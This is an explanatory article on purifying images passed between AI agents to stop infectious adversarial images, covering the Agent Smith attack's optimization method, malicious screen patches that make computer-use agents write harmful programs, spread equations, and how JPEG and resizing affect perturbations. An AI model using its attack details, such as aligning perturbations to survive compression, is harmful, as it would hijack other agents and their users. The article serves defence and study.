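# Purifying images passed between AI agents to stop infectious adversarial images

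## How one image can spread harmful behaviour between agents

Image purification is a defence for groups of AI agents that send each other pictures. A filter alters every image sent between agents, for instance by resizing or compressing it, to disable signals hidden in the pixels while keeping the visible content usable. The filter is meant to stop infectious adversarial images, which contain small engineered changes that make an agent misbehave and pass the image on. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described the first attack of this kind. In its simulations, one image infected almost every agent in a population within a few dozen rounds of conversation.

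### Models, agents and perturbations

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. An agent is a vision-language model with a memory and the ability to act or to message other agents. Agents that work with pictures often store the ones they receive in an image album. The album has a fixed size, so once it is full, each new image replaces the oldest one.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, designed to make a model behave as the attacker wants. The attacker usually needs a copy of the model to calculate how brightening or darkening each pixel slightly would affect the output. They then adjust every pixel in the direction that favours the output they want, and repeat the process many thousands of times. A perturbation budget limits the total change, mostly to keep people from noticing it. A pixel budget allows changes anywhere in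 the image but limits how much each colour value can change, for example to 8 of the 255 brightness levels (written 8/255). A border budget allows any colour change, but only within a thin frame along the image's edge. On the 336-by-336-pixel images that Gu and colleagues started from, a frame six pixels wide covers about 7% of the area.

Both kinds of perturbation depend on fairly exact pixel values, and purification exploits this. A purifier is any transform meant to destroy a possible perturbation in an image while keeping the content. Every image goes through it, so nobody has to judge which ones are malicious. The natural place to apply it is the hop, the transfer of an image from one agent to another.

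### How the image travels in a pairwise chat

The simulation in *Agent Smith* gives each agent a character (a name, a species, a hobby, a catchphrase), an album of ten everyday pictures and a text memory of its last three exchanges. In every round, the software randomly splits the agents into questioners and answerers and pairs them. Each pair's chat has five steps.

1. The questioner writes a plan, a short text about which picture it would like to pick, on the basis of its character and its chat history. It sees no image at this point.
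2. A retrieval program compares the plan with every picture in the questioner's album and takes out the best match.
3. The questioner looks at that picture and writes a question about it.
4. The answerer receives the picture and the question and writes an answer.
5. Both agents store the question and answer as text, and the answerer also stores the picture in its album.

The last step adds the retrieved picture to the answerer's album, and neither model controls this. The retrieval program can then pick the picture again from that album in a later round. Pictures are copied only from questioner to answerer.

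The program retrieves pictures using CLIP, a pair of encoders separate from the agent's vision-language model. CLIP turns texts and images into lists of numbers, giving similar numbers to a picture and a text that fits it. For each picture, the program multiplies each number in the plan's list by the corresponding number in the picture's list and adds up the products. It retrieves the picture with the highest sum.

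From this set-up Gu and colleagues derive three conditions that an ideal infectious image has to meet:

- whatever the plan, the image scores higher than every other picture in the album;
- whatever the questioner's chat history, the image makes it write a particular harmful question;
- whatever the answerer's chat history, the image together with that question makes it write a particular harmful answer.

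To approximate all three with one picture, they first ran 64 agents for 32 rounds without any attack and drew 512 chats from the record. Then they optimized the pixels against a weighted sum of three quantities,

L = λ_R·L_R + λ_Q·L_Q + λ_A·L_A.

The first term, L_R, is the negative of the average CLIP score between the image and the 512 recorded plans, so lowering it makes retrieval more likely. L_Q and L_A measure how improbable the harmful sentence is, word by word, when the model writes a question (L_Q) or an answer (L_A). L_R had a weight of 1, and L_Q and L_A had weights of 0.5 each. The attacker needs access to the inner workings of the vision-language model and the CLIP encoders, plus a sample of ordinary conversation. The sample can be smaller than 512 chats, but infection is then generally slower.

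### Two links that a purifier can break

Of the three conditions, only retrieval determines whether the image spreads. The harmful question and answer are symptoms of carrying it. The transmission rate (β) is the chance that an agent carrying the image passes it to an uninfected partner in a chat. Gu and colleagues therefore compute it as the rate at which the retrieval program selects the image. The symptom rate (α) is the chance that a carrying agent behaves harmfully in a given round.

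An adversarial image can keep spreading between agents' albums even when the agents that hold it don't produce the target sentence. In the study's attacks with budgets below a six-pixel border or 8/255 per pixel, some images did not cause the expected spread of harmful output. In three such cases with a four-pixel border, the transmission rate stayed high throughout, while the symptom rate was low or collapsed partway. Many of the agents still came close to the target sentence, adding a clause or swapping one insult for another, but the study's exact-match criterion counted those replies as harmless.

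A purifier could have the same partial effect. If it spoils the image for the vision-language model but leaves the CLIP score intact, harmful replies stop but the image keeps spreading. It could then still affect any agent that receives a copy in better condition or whose model reacts differently. If the purifier lowers the CLIP score enough, the image stays in the album but agents stop retrieving it and passing it on. Lowering the score may also be easier, because the image has to outscore nine others in every chat, and a transform only has to push it below one of them to stop it spreading in that round. How well real transforms achieve either effect has to be tested. The one test in *Agent Smith* with resized, flipped and JPEG-compressed images used an image made to withstand those changes.

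*Cowpox* (2025), which proposes a defence for the same setting, describes a different link between the two groups, in which the malicious output in turn helps the image to spread. That may hold where harmful text enters the chat history and influences later plans. In Gu and colleagues' account, though, the output plays no part in transmission.

### How fast it spread

The main experiments used 256 agents, all running the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023. One agent received the image at the start. The harmful sentences came from AdvBench, a public collection of 574 harmful strings, excluding the few that LLaVA-1.5 would produce without any attack. An agent counted as infected only if it reproduced the chosen sentence exactly. The table gives averages over five of these sentences in the harder of two versions of the simulation, where the agents write longer and more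 varied messages.

| Budget | Infected at least once by round 8 | By round 16 | By round 24 | Showing symptoms in round 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border, 6 pixels | 16.7% | 89.0% | 99.5% | 98.1% |
| Border, 8 pixels | 20.9% | 92.0% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| Whole image, 8/255 | 17.1% | 89.3% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| Whole image, 16/255 | 17.7% | 88.2% | 99.5% | 98.8% |

Above the minimum at which the attack works, the budget made little difference. The spread was almost as fast as the chat format allows. A carrier asks the questions in half of its chats on average, so in the early rounds the number of carriers can grow by at most about half per round. At that rate, a single carrier becomes 256 in about 14 rounds. The measured populations passed 90% after 16 or 17 rounds.

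For comparison, Gu and colleagues considered an attacker who has no infectious image and must compromise agents one per round. Even if every attempt succeeds, that attacker reaches only 32 of the 256 agents after 32 rounds. Two cruder attempts to start a chain reaction infected no agents. One used a picture with the instructions written on it in plain letters, and the other used a text message urging the agent to repeat and spread the harmful sentence.

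Changes to the agents' memory had modest effects. Lengthening chat histories to as many as 15 exchanges had little effect. A smaller album slowed the spread because agents lost the image sooner, which raised the recovery rate (γ, the chance per round that an agent carrying the image loses it). With a six-pixel border, 54% of agents showed symptoms in round 16 when albums held two pictures, compared with 78% when they held ten. The share of agents with symptoms still reached 90% with the smaller album, but about five rounds later.

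The paper's title refers to a run with just over a million agents, in which the infection ratio approached 100% after 27 to 31 rounds. The figure presenting this run describes a single infected agent at the start, but the experiment planted the image in 1,024 albums, about one in a thousand, to save computing time. Even so, the run occupied eight data-centre graphics processors for nearly a month, and it covered only one harmful sentence. Growth at this stage is exponential, so starting from one album would add about 14 rounds under the study's idealized growth law. The result is therefore good evidence that the spread does not die out in a large population, but weaker evidence that it takes 27 to 31 rounds from a single source.

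The harmful output can be a software command as well as an insult or a threat. In another run, the target was a line of code of the sort agents use to call software functions, and almost all agents produced it before round 24. The function was a placeholder that only printed a message, so the experiment did not demonstrate the damage a real function call could cause.

These results all come from 2024 tests on small open models, in a simulation that favours the attacker. Every agent used the same retrieval encoder, partners met at random, and each conversation began with a picture from the album. An infectious image would have far fewer chances to spread in an office system where agents forward only the images a task requires. LLaVA-1.5 is also not representative of the models that companies deploy in 2026.

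The attacker had also optimized the images against the same models that the agents ran on. In one run, half of the agents used LLaVA-1.5 and the other half used InstructBLIP, a different open model. Nearly all agents of both types succumbed to an image that the attacker had crafted on both models at once. The run shows that one image can hold perturbations for two models, but it does not test whether an image made for one model works on another. Work on a different kind of agent gives better evidence on that.

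### Malicious image patches on a computer screen

Some agents operate a computer for a user. The agent takes a screenshot, and a program called a screen parser marks the buttons, text fields and pictures with numbered boxes and describes them in words. A vision-language model reads the marked screenshot and the descriptions, then writes a few lines of code that the computer executes as mouse clicks and keystrokes. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) asked in *MIP against Agent* whether a picture could take control of this process just by appearing on the screen.

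Their malicious image patches are perturbed regions that fill about a seventh of the screen, either as part of the desktop background or as the picture in a social media post. The attacker cannot change the rest of the screen. The perturbation has to make the model write a complete malicious program, word for word. One of the two test programs opened a command window and filled the computer's memory with junk, and the other opened a pornographic website. The agent shrinks its screenshot before the model reads it, so the team included an approximation of that shrinking in the optimization. A working patch therefore survives one transform of the type that a purifier might apply, at least when the attacker knows the transform in advance.

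A patch optimized for one user request and one screenshot worked every time on that pair but never on a different screenshot. Patches optimized over 12 requests and 12 screenshots together also worked on requests and screenshots not used in the optimization. They succeeded in 100% of trials when the model always chose its most likely next word, and in 75% to 90% when it chose with the ordinary amount of randomness. With an unfamiliar screen parser, the success rate without randomness fell to between 40% and 98%, depending on the setting and the program. In another test, the agent first spent up to ten steps on the innocent task of opening a social media site and summarizing the latest posts. The researchers then inserted the patch into screenshots of the site. On unfamiliar screens, it worked in 67% of trials for one program and 42% for the other, again without randomness.

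This attack does not yet spread between agents, since the patch affects only agents that see it. Aichberger and colleagues point out that the malicious program could also tell the agent to like, share or repost the picture. Other agents would then see it in their own feeds and do the same, creating a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help. The paper refers to a "first demonstration" of such a worm, but neither test program posted anything, and no second agent received a patch from a first. The proposal is still plausible, because an agent that can be made to open a website can presumably be made to press a share button.

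### Transfer between models as a limit on spread

A worm of this kind would meet agents that run on many different models, so Aichberger and colleagues tested a patch optimized against three members of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision family at once. This took about 74,000 optimization steps, compared with 20,000 for a comparable patch against one model. The patch worked on all three models in at least 92% of trials, even with randomness. It failed on the fourth member of the family, which they had left out of the optimization. That model became slightly more likely to write the malicious program, but still did not produce it.

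The patch did not transfer to the fourth model even though that model is the same size as one of the other three (90 billion parameters) and had the same type of training as another. Aichberger and colleagues add that two earlier research groups had the same problem with other vision-language models. If a patch does not transfer between such similar models, it is unlikely to work on a competitor's model whose inner workings the attacker has never seen.

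The paper replies that scale may compensate, since with hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. This is a fair point about the first victims, but for a chain to sustain itself, each hijacked agent must expose, on average, at least one further agent that the same patch can hijack. Every model in use that the patch does not cover makes this less likely. An attacker can add models to the optimization one by one if their internals are public, but the optimization becomes more demanding with each addition.

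In the *Agent Smith* setting, a mixture of models protects much less if all the agents share the same retrieval encoder. An agent there passes an image on because CLIP ranks it first, regardless of how the agent's vision-language model responds to it. If a population used ten different models but one encoder, an image that affected only one of the models would therefore keep circulating, because agents running the other nine would pass it on without being affected themselves. This follows from the way the chat works, but nobody appears to have tested it.

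Shared encoders are a weak point in a second way. Many vision-language models read images through an encoder that its developers have published separately. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack on the encoder alone, which takes less computation than an attack on the full model, and argues that the resulting images can be used against any system built on the same encoder. In its example, the model describes a military tank as an ambulance. Causing a false description requires much less precision than producing a malicious program that has to be correct to the letter, so this does not contradict the failure that Aichberger and colleagues report. Retrieval also requires less precision, because the encoder only has to give the image a numerical representation close to those of the right texts. Transfer through a shared encoder is therefore more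 likely to help an image spread between agents than to help it do precise harm once it reaches them.

### What is known about newer models

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) report the most recent experiments on image-borne spread in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*. To test a defence that cleans infected albums, they reran the *Agent Smith* attack on 128 agents, four of which carried the image at the start. With LLaVA-1.5 and a budget of 16/255, every agent had shown symptoms at least once by round 24. With Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model with 7 billion parameters, every agent also showed symptoms at some point, though never more than 91% in the same round. The attack is therefore not specific to LLaVA-1.5. But this is again a simulation with small open models and one model per population, and it extends the evidence by about a year of model development.

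There is no known test of image-borne spread on models released in 2026 and no known case in a deployed system, though unpublished tests may exist. The closest report from practice concerns a single model. In July 2026, the security company DeepKeep presented InkJect, an image that looks blank to people but contains an instruction for the model. According to Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, it can lead a model to create an extra administrator account. Hidden instructions in images therefore remain a problem, but the report does not mention the image being passed between agents.

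There is evidence on current models for self-spreading text. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents work on a shared coding project and instructed one of them to win the others over to a cause. A message in favour of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but no agents running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted it. Harmless causes, such as whale welfare, spread more widely. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of this spread.

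That reassurance may not apply to images. Text of this sort spreads only if a model repeats it, and more capable models seem less likely to do so. Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish the text they study from attacks in which a shared memory stores content and returns it verbatim, so that the architecture does the copying. The chat in *Agent Smith* is of this second type. A warning in the instructions might make the vision-language model more careful about what it writes, but the program that ranks the album only compares numbers from CLIP and does not use the warning. To change the ranking, a defender has to change the encoder, the contents of the album, or the image itself before it enters the album.

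## How effective the purifier must be, and where to place it

A purifier can end an outbreak without stopping every copy of the image, but each agent must pass on fewer than one working copy, on average, over the whole time it holds the image. Gu and colleagues derived this condition from a short equation for the spread, and defenders can use the equation to set a numerical target.

### The spread equation

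Let c be the share of agents that carry the image. In each round, N agents form N/2 pairs. A chat can create a new carrier only if the questioner has the image and the answerer does not. With random pairing, the chance of this is c(1 − c), and the image then passes with probability β, the transmission rate. The expected number of new carriers per round is (N/2) × βc(1 − c). Dividing by N gives the expected share of agents that become carriers each round, βc(1 − c)/2. The factor of one half arises because each chat involves two agents and the image can pass in only one direction.

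Carriers also lose the image, at the recovery rate γ, as new pictures push it out of their albums. Subtracting this loss gives

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

While carriers are rare, 1 − c is close to 1, so their share grows at a rate of about β/2 − γ. If β is at most 2γ, the infection dies out from any starting level. If β is larger, the share of carriers moves towards the level where gains equal losses:

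c = 1 − 2γ/β.

Early in an outbreak, a carrier passes the image on β/2 times per round and holds it for about 1/γ rounds, so it creates β/(2γ) new carriers in total. This number equals one at the threshold, β = 2γ, which does not depend on the size of the population.

A defender should aim well below the threshold, where an infection declines exponentially. Exactly at the threshold, it fades very slowly. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, an infection that starts at 50% of agents takes 40 rounds to halve and another 80 to halve again.

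Gu and colleagues compared the equation with a simulation of 16,384 agents that used preset rates, and the simulated curves matched the theory. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, 75% of agents should end up carrying the image. If carriers show symptoms 95% of the time, about 71% of agents should misbehave in any round. The match confirms the algebra for constant rates, but in a real chat the recovery rate changes as the infection spreads.

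### A worked estimate for a ten-image album

The figures in this example are estimates from the equation. An agent answers in about half of its rounds and stores one picture each time, so ten new pictures push the infectious image out of a ten-image album after about 20 rounds. That makes γ about 0.05. If the retrieval program always picks the infectious image and there is no purifier, β is 1. Each early carrier then creates ten others, and 90% of agents end up carrying the image.

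Now suppose a purifier blocks 80% of transmissions, so β falls to 0.2. The early growth rate drops ninefold, from 0.45 to 0.05 per round, but each carrier still infects two others, and half the population ends up carrying the image. To stop the spread, the purifier has to block 90% of transmissions, which brings β down to 0.1.

A short test could easily miss this difference. With 80% blocked and one carrier among 256 agents at the start, the equation predicts that only about 2% of agents would be carriers after 32 rounds, the length of Gu and colleagues' comparison runs, so the outbreak would look contained while it was still growing. A single copy can also disappear by chance before it spreads, which the equation leaves out because it describes large populations. A tester should therefore start with several carriers and run the simulation for much longer, or measure β directly and compare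 it with 2γ.

Incomplete coverage has a similar effect to a weak filter. Suppose the purifier works perfectly but only 80% of agents use it on the images they receive. A carrier acting as questioner then meets an unprotected answerer in 20% of its chats, so the average transmission rate is 0.2. This is above the 0.1 threshold, so the infection persists. It reaches fewer agents than it would if every agent used a purifier that blocked 80% of infectious images, because protected agents never become carriers. Half of the unprotected agents end up with the image, or 10% of the whole population.

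When coverage and effectiveness are both below 100%, their product must reach the required 90%. A purifier that blocks 95% of transmissions on 95% of receivers blocks 90.25% overall, which is just enough. This calculation assumes that agents meet at random. If the unprotected agents mostly talk to each other, for instance because they all belong to one supplier, the image can circulate among them as if there were no purifier.

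*Cowpox* gives two reasons why high coverage may be hard to achieve. Running a defence on every agent takes a lot of computation in a large system, and the defender may be unable to change the code of some agents. The paper assumes that the defender controls only a few agents, in which case purification at the receivers cannot reach the threshold.

The 90% figure also depends on how agents delete pictures. With a ten-image album, the figure would stay the same if agents sent each picture to ten others at once, because the extra arrivals would push an adversarial image out ten times sooner. If agents instead kept every picture for 20 rounds regardless of how many arrived, an early carrier sending to ten agents at once would create about 100 new carriers rather than ten, and the purifier would have to block 99%. If agents never delete pictures, γ is zero and no blocking rate below 100% is enough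 in the long run. Before choosing a purifier, a defender needs to know how many agents typically receive a stored picture before the system deletes it.

### What smaller albums change

A smaller album loses the image sooner, so the purifier can block a smaller share of transmissions. With two pictures, the image leaves after about four rounds, so γ is about 0.25 and the purifier must block 50% of transmissions. In general, if β would otherwise be 1, the purifier must block at least 1 − 1/B of transmissions for an album of B pictures. By the same equation, 1 − 1/B is also the share of agents that should end up carrying the image without a purifier.

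The table sets these estimates beside measurements by Gu and colleagues for images with a six-pixel border and no purifier.

| Pictures in album | Estimated rounds before loss | Required blocking rate (estimate) | Agents with symptoms in round 16 | Average round when symptoms reached 90% of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 53.8% | 23.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 75% | 80.0% | 18.2 |
| 6 | 12 | 83% | 88.3% | 17.0 |
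| 8 | 16 | 88% | 86.3% | 18.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 90% | 78.1% | 18.4 |

The two-picture album slowed the spread. The spread also slowed slightly when the album grew from six pictures to ten, but Gu and colleagues attribute this to a different cause. They say that in a larger album, more ordinary pictures compete with the infectious one for retrieval, which lowers β.

With two-picture albums, the infection passed 90% by about round 23 instead of levelling off at the 50% the equation predicts. Images with the other three budgets produced nearly the same result. With ten-picture albums, the share of LLaVA-1.5 agents with symptoms peaked at 100% in Ma and colleagues' runs without a defence, also above the predicted 90%.

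The likely reason is that carriers receive new copies of the adversarial image. The answerer stores the retrieved picture even if its album already contains a copy. As the infection spreads, more of an agent's partners are carriers, so a new copy often arrives before the old one leaves. The real recovery rate therefore falls during an outbreak, but the equation keeps it constant.

A small change to the calculation accounts for this. An agent carries the image if at least one of the last B pictures it received was a working copy. If partners are random, the final share of carriers must satisfy

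c = 1 − (1 − βc)^B.

With β = 1, the solution is 100% for any album of two or more pictures, which fits the measurements much better. With ten pictures per album and 80% of transmissions blocked, the solution is about 84% instead of 50%. Early growth is also faster than the constant rate implies, because an album keeps a copy until enough new pictures have arrived. This makes the slowdown from an 80% filter closer to sixfold than ninefold.

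The threshold stays the same, because fresh copies are rare when there are few carriers. A defender can still use β ≤ 2γ as a target, but an outbreak above the threshold would probably grow much larger than 1 − 2γ/β. Shrinking the album from ten pictures to two would lower the required blocking rate from 90% to 50%, but the agent would lose most of its visual memory. Nobody appears to have tested a small album and a purifier together.

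### Survival over several hops

Applying a modest purifier at every hop doesn't necessarily make it strong. If each hop were an independent trial, an image with a 20% chance of surviving one hop would have a 0.2^5, or about 0.03%, chance of surviving five. This calculation is wrong when every agent applies the same fixed transform, because the hops are then not independent.

An adversarial image that still works after the first hop will probably still work after the fifth, because repeating the same resizing or compression has little further effect. Once the first agent has shrunk the image to a standard size, resizing it to that size again changes nothing. Similarly, a second JPEG compression at the same setting removes little that the first left in.

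Suppose a laboratory runs 100 attack images through a fixed purifier, and 20 of them still work. The purifier has reduced β to about 0 for 80 images and left it near 1 for the other 20, which can spread as if there were no filter. An attacker with a copy of the purifier can try many images in private and release only one that survives. The purifier therefore has to meet the threshold for the most durable image an attacker can make, and an average β of about 0.2 across the test images can hide that one.

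Random transforms, such as resizing to a different size at each hop, give the purifier a new chance to disrupt the attack each time. But multiplying the average survival rate across hops underestimates how many attack images survive, because some are tougher than others. For example, if half of the images have a 90% chance of surviving each hop and the other half have a 10% chance, almost 30% survive five hops, nearly all of them the tougher kind. Using the average rate of 50% would give only about 3%.

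Infectious images can survive random changes if they are optimized for them. Gu and colleagues resized pictures to between 224 and 448 pixels, flipped half of them and compressed half as JPEGs at quality 75. Their infectious images, optimized against the same changes and given larger perturbation budgets than usual, still reached about 90% of agents. The infection ratio then fluctuated from round to round, so the changes did interrupt some harmful replies, but too few to end the outbreak.

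If an agent stores the purified copy, the next purifier works on that copy, so random damage to both the perturbation and the picture can build up over successive hops. If the agent stores the original and purifies only a temporary copy, the next hop starts again from the attacker's exact pixels. A realistic test should therefore follow one image through a chain of agents that store pictures as the real system does, and record at each hop whether the retrieval program still selects it.

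### Carriage without symptoms

The share of agents that misbehave in a given round is α × c, the symptom rate times the share of carriers. Because α does not appear in the spread equation, a purifier that lowers only α reduces misbehavior in that round without slowing the spread.

In some of Gu and colleagues' failed four-pixel attacks, α suddenly dropped while β stayed high. One reason they suggest is that the conversations had come to differ from the ones the attacker used to optimize the image, so the image no longer produced the exact sentence.

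A purifier placed just before the vision-language model could have the same effect. Suppose it cuts α from 0.95 to 0.05 in a population of 256 agents, 90% of which carry the image. The number of agents behaving harmfully each round falls from about 219 to about 12, but about 230 still hold a working copy of the image. If the operator then installs a new model that reacts to the purified image, or switches the purifier off for an update, the remaining carriers can all start misbehaving at once. Defences that detect harmful text, such as the one in *Cowpox*, would also have fewer warning signs before then.

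Defenders should therefore measure carriage and symptoms separately. To measure carriage, they can put a purified attack image into albums of ordinary pictures and count how often the retrieval program selects it for realistic plans. This count gives β directly and does not require the model to produce harmful output.

### Where to purify

An image passes several points on its way from one agent's album to another agent's model. The table compares them.

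| Where the purifier runs | What it covers | Works if the sender is compromised? | Stored copy clean? | Rates it can lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, before sending | Images from senders that run it | No | Only if the sender ran it | α and β |
| Shared gateway | Image data that passes through the gateway | Yes | Yes | α and β |
| Receiver, before storage | Everything that agent takes in | Yes | Yes | α and β |
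| Before the retrieval encoder | The ranking of stored pictures | Yes | No | β |
| Before the vision-language model | What the model sees | Yes | No | α |

"Clean" here means that the agent keeps only the purified file. An image that survives purification remains dangerous wherever the purifier runs.

If the sender is responsible for purification, an attacker who runs one of the agents can skip it. The damage is limited if all other agents purify what they send. The attacker's agent would infect one partner every two rounds on average, and each partner would hold the image for about 20 rounds, so about ten agents would carry a working copy at any time. Those agents would purify the image before passing it on, so there would be no chain reaction. This estimate assumes that a hijacked agent cannot turn off its purifier. For agents that can execute code, the purifier should run in a separate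 program that the agent has no permission to change.

Purifying only the copy that goes to the retrieval encoder can stop the spread. But if the image still ranks first, the agent sends the original, and an unprotected receiver gets the attacker's exact pixels. Purifying the image before storage avoids this, because the agent deletes the original and uses the purified copy for ranking, reading and forwarding. To protect the current conversation as well, the agent has to purify the image before its own model reads it.

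The receiver is also the only one of these points that can cover images from outside the agent network. The malicious patches that Aichberger and colleagues tested reach an agent through screenshots, which would not pass through a gateway between agents. The receiver has to treat screenshots and downloaded pictures the same way as pictures from other agents.

A shared gateway, a server that relays messages between agents, can protect agents whose code the defender cannot change. How much it covers depends on how the messages carry images. Two widely used standards are the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to delegate work to each other, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to access tools and data sources.

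In the current version of A2A, a message consists of parts, which can be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Google Cloud documents the same fields, along with a content-type label such as "image/png". MCP similarly lets a message contain either the image itself, encoded as text, or a link to a resource that the receiver reads separately (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

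A gateway can purify an image inside a message by decoding it, transforming it and replacing the original with the result. Links are harder to handle because, if the gateway forwards only the address, the receiver may download the original by another route. The server at that address could also give the gateway a harmless picture and the receiver an infectious one. The gateway should therefore download the picture itself, purify it and replace the link with one to its own copy. It should also identify images by their bytes, since a malicious sender can mislabel them.

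Caches should hold only the purified version of a picture. The July 2026 version of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026) supports caching when a program reads a resource, so the program can keep a copy for later requests. If it cached the picture before purification, later readers can receive the original without a new download.

One task can also use several channels. An A2A agent may offer the same service over three interfaces, and it can send updates through an open connection or post them to an address the client has registered. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare says that a request can reach an agent through A2A and then continue to MCP servers through a gateway, with separate monitoring for each layer. A purifier on the MCP gateway would miss images that travel directly between agents over A2A. A defender has to list every route that can carry an image and count transmissions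 over uncovered routes as unprotected when estimating β.

These protocols don't establish whether a sender can be trusted. A2A treats the other agent as opaque. A client cannot inspect that agent's memory, model or tools, so it cannot check whether the agent purified an image or kept a working copy. Agents can sign the public description of their services, but a valid signature only shows that nobody has altered the description. When agents belong to different organizations, each receiver should purify incoming images itself, even if the sender says it already has.

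A new purifier on incoming images also leaves existing albums untouched, so the defender should purify the stored images once before the agents resume contact. Ma and colleagues tested a related approach in which agents search their albums for infectious images and delete them before interacting. Transmission stayed near zero from the start, and at most 5.5% of agents ever showed symptoms. Cleaning the albums once is not enough if β remains above the threshold. In the undefended ten-image example, removing the infectious image from nine out of ten carriers would lower the share of agents carrying it from 90% to 9%, but by the spread equation that share would return to 80% about ten rounds later.

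## Re-encoding, resizing and JPEG compression

Whether the transmission rate stays below the threshold depends on what the purifier does to the pixels. The simplest purifiers shrink the image and save it as a new JPEG file, which any image library can do. This removes data hidden in the original file and usually breaks perturbations that weren't designed to survive it, but it does much less against those that were.

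### From the incoming file to a new one

A purifier of this type works in six steps.

1. Decode the file. The purifier identifies the format from the bytes and rejects files that are damaged or too large. It reads only the picture, so anything appended after the image data, such as a script or a second file, disappears.
2. Strip the metadata. Image files can contain captions, comments, location data and a small preview picture. An agent whose software reads captions could take an instruction from one, and the preview need not match the main picture. The purifier has to apply any stored rotation and colour settings before it deletes them, or the picture may come out sideways or in the wrong colours.
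3. Convert to pixels. Every picture becomes a grid with three colour values per pixel, each from 0 to 255. Transparent areas get a fixed background colour, because otherwise the same file could look different in two programs.
4. Resize the grid, which averages neighbouring pixels.
5. Compress the result, which rounds away fine detail.
6. Save a new file and delete the original.

Only resizing and compression are meant to damage a perturbation. A purifier that skips both and re-encodes the pixel grid in a lossless format such as PNG removes the hidden file data, but an ordinary picture keeps exactly the same colour values. An infectious image therefore gets the same score from the retrieval program and has the same effect on the model.

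Resizing should come before compression because JPEG works on a fixed grid of small blocks. An attacker can fit a perturbation to that grid, but resizing moves the picture's content relative to the grid, so the attacker has to predict both operations.

### How JPEG rounds away detail

JPEG separates brightness from colour and usually stores the colour at half the width and height, because people notice fine detail less in colour than in brightness. It then cuts each layer into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and processes each block separately.

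The encoder describes a block as a sum of 64 fixed patterns. The simplest is a uniform shade, most of the others are waves of different widths, and the finest resembles a checkerboard. The discrete cosine transform calculates how much of each pattern the block contains. For the pattern numbered (u, v), with u and v from 0 to 7, this amount is the coefficient

F(u,v) = Σ f(x,y) · b_u(x) · b_v(y).

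Here f(x,y) is the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, minus 128, and the sum runs over all 64 pixels. The wave b_u(x) equals ½·cos((2x + 1)uπ/16), except that b_0(x) is always 1/√8. This scaling makes the transform orthonormal, so it loses no information, and the squares of the 64 coefficients add up to the same total as the squares of the 64 values of f.

The loss comes from rounding. The encoder divides each coefficient F by a step size q, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores that number. The decoder multiplies the stored number by q, which gives q × round(F/q). A coefficient with a magnitude below q/2 becomes zero.

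The JPEG standard includes a sample table of step sizes for brightness, with small steps for smooth patterns and large steps for fine ones. Common software scales this table according to the quality setting. Quality 50 uses the table unchanged, quality 75 halves the steps and quality 25 doubles them. Some programs have their own tables, so "quality 75" can mean different amounts of rounding. A defender should therefore test with the same encoder that the live system uses.

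### What survives at quality 75

Suppose a perturbation randomly raises or lowers the brightness of each pixel by 8 levels. Random changes are spread evenly, on average, across the 64 patterns, and the transform preserves the sum of squares, so each coefficient also changes by about 8. The table shows how rounding affects this change and one that an attacker has designed to match the finest pattern.

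| Change of 8 levels per pixel | Pattern | Change in coefficient | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Finest | About 8 | 50 | Rounds to zero in more than 99% of blocks if the clean value is near zero |
| Random | Smoothest | About 8 | 6 to 8 | Alters the stored value about two times in three |
| Matched to the finest pattern | Finest | About 53 | 50 | Survives as 50 |

The attacker adds 8 levels wherever the pattern is positive and subtracts 8 wherever it is negative, so the contributions of all 64 pixels add up instead of partly cancelling. Along each side of the block, the absolute values of the wave b_7 sum to about 2.56, so the coefficient changes by 8 × 2.56 × 2.56, or about 53.

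Rounding can even strengthen such a change. At 4 levels per pixel, the matched change is about 26, just over half the step of 50. If the clean value is zero, the decoder returns 50, nearly twice the original change. At quality 50 the step is 99, and the decoder returns 99 for the 8-level change of 53. The defender has to lower the quality to about 46 before the 8-level change rounds to zero, and the attacker can then switch to a pattern with a smaller step.

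Whether a perturbation survives JPEG therefore depends at least as much on its arrangement as on its budget. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) names the suppression of fine detail as the main reason both formats help against simple attacks on image classifiers. That fits the random case in the table. But JPEG is weak against perturbations in the smooth patterns, which it has to preserve because they hold most of what makes a picture recognizable.

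### Resizing, flips, blur, noise and bit depth

Resizing replaces groups of neighbouring pixels with weighted averages. If the purifier halves the width and height by simple averaging, each new pixel is the mean of four old ones. Random changes of 8 levels to the old pixels partly cancel, leaving a change of about 4. A checkerboard of plus and minus 8 cancels completely, while a change of plus 8 on all four pixels survives in full. Enlarging the picture again does not recover the lost detail.

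The strength of resizing depends on the scale factor. A factor of 0.9 keeps most text legible and is a sensible first test, whereas 0.5 can make small print unreadable. Many models resize every image to a fixed input size, and an attacker who knows that size will already have allowed for it, as Aichberger and colleagues did with screenshots. Choosing the factor at random for each image makes attacks harder, but Gu and colleagues' infectious images survived random resizing.

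A horizontal flip keeps every colour value and changes only its position. Its strength can't be adjusted. It also makes text unreadable, so it is unsuitable for screenshots and documents. In an agent network, if one agent flips the picture and the next flips it again, the second agent holds the attacker's exact pixels. A flip is therefore only useful together with a transform that destroys information.

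Blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours without changing the picture's size. A wider blur removes coarser patterns but also thin lines and small letters. A window of 3 by 3 pixels is the usual minimum, and a defender should widen it only if tests show that attacks still succeed.

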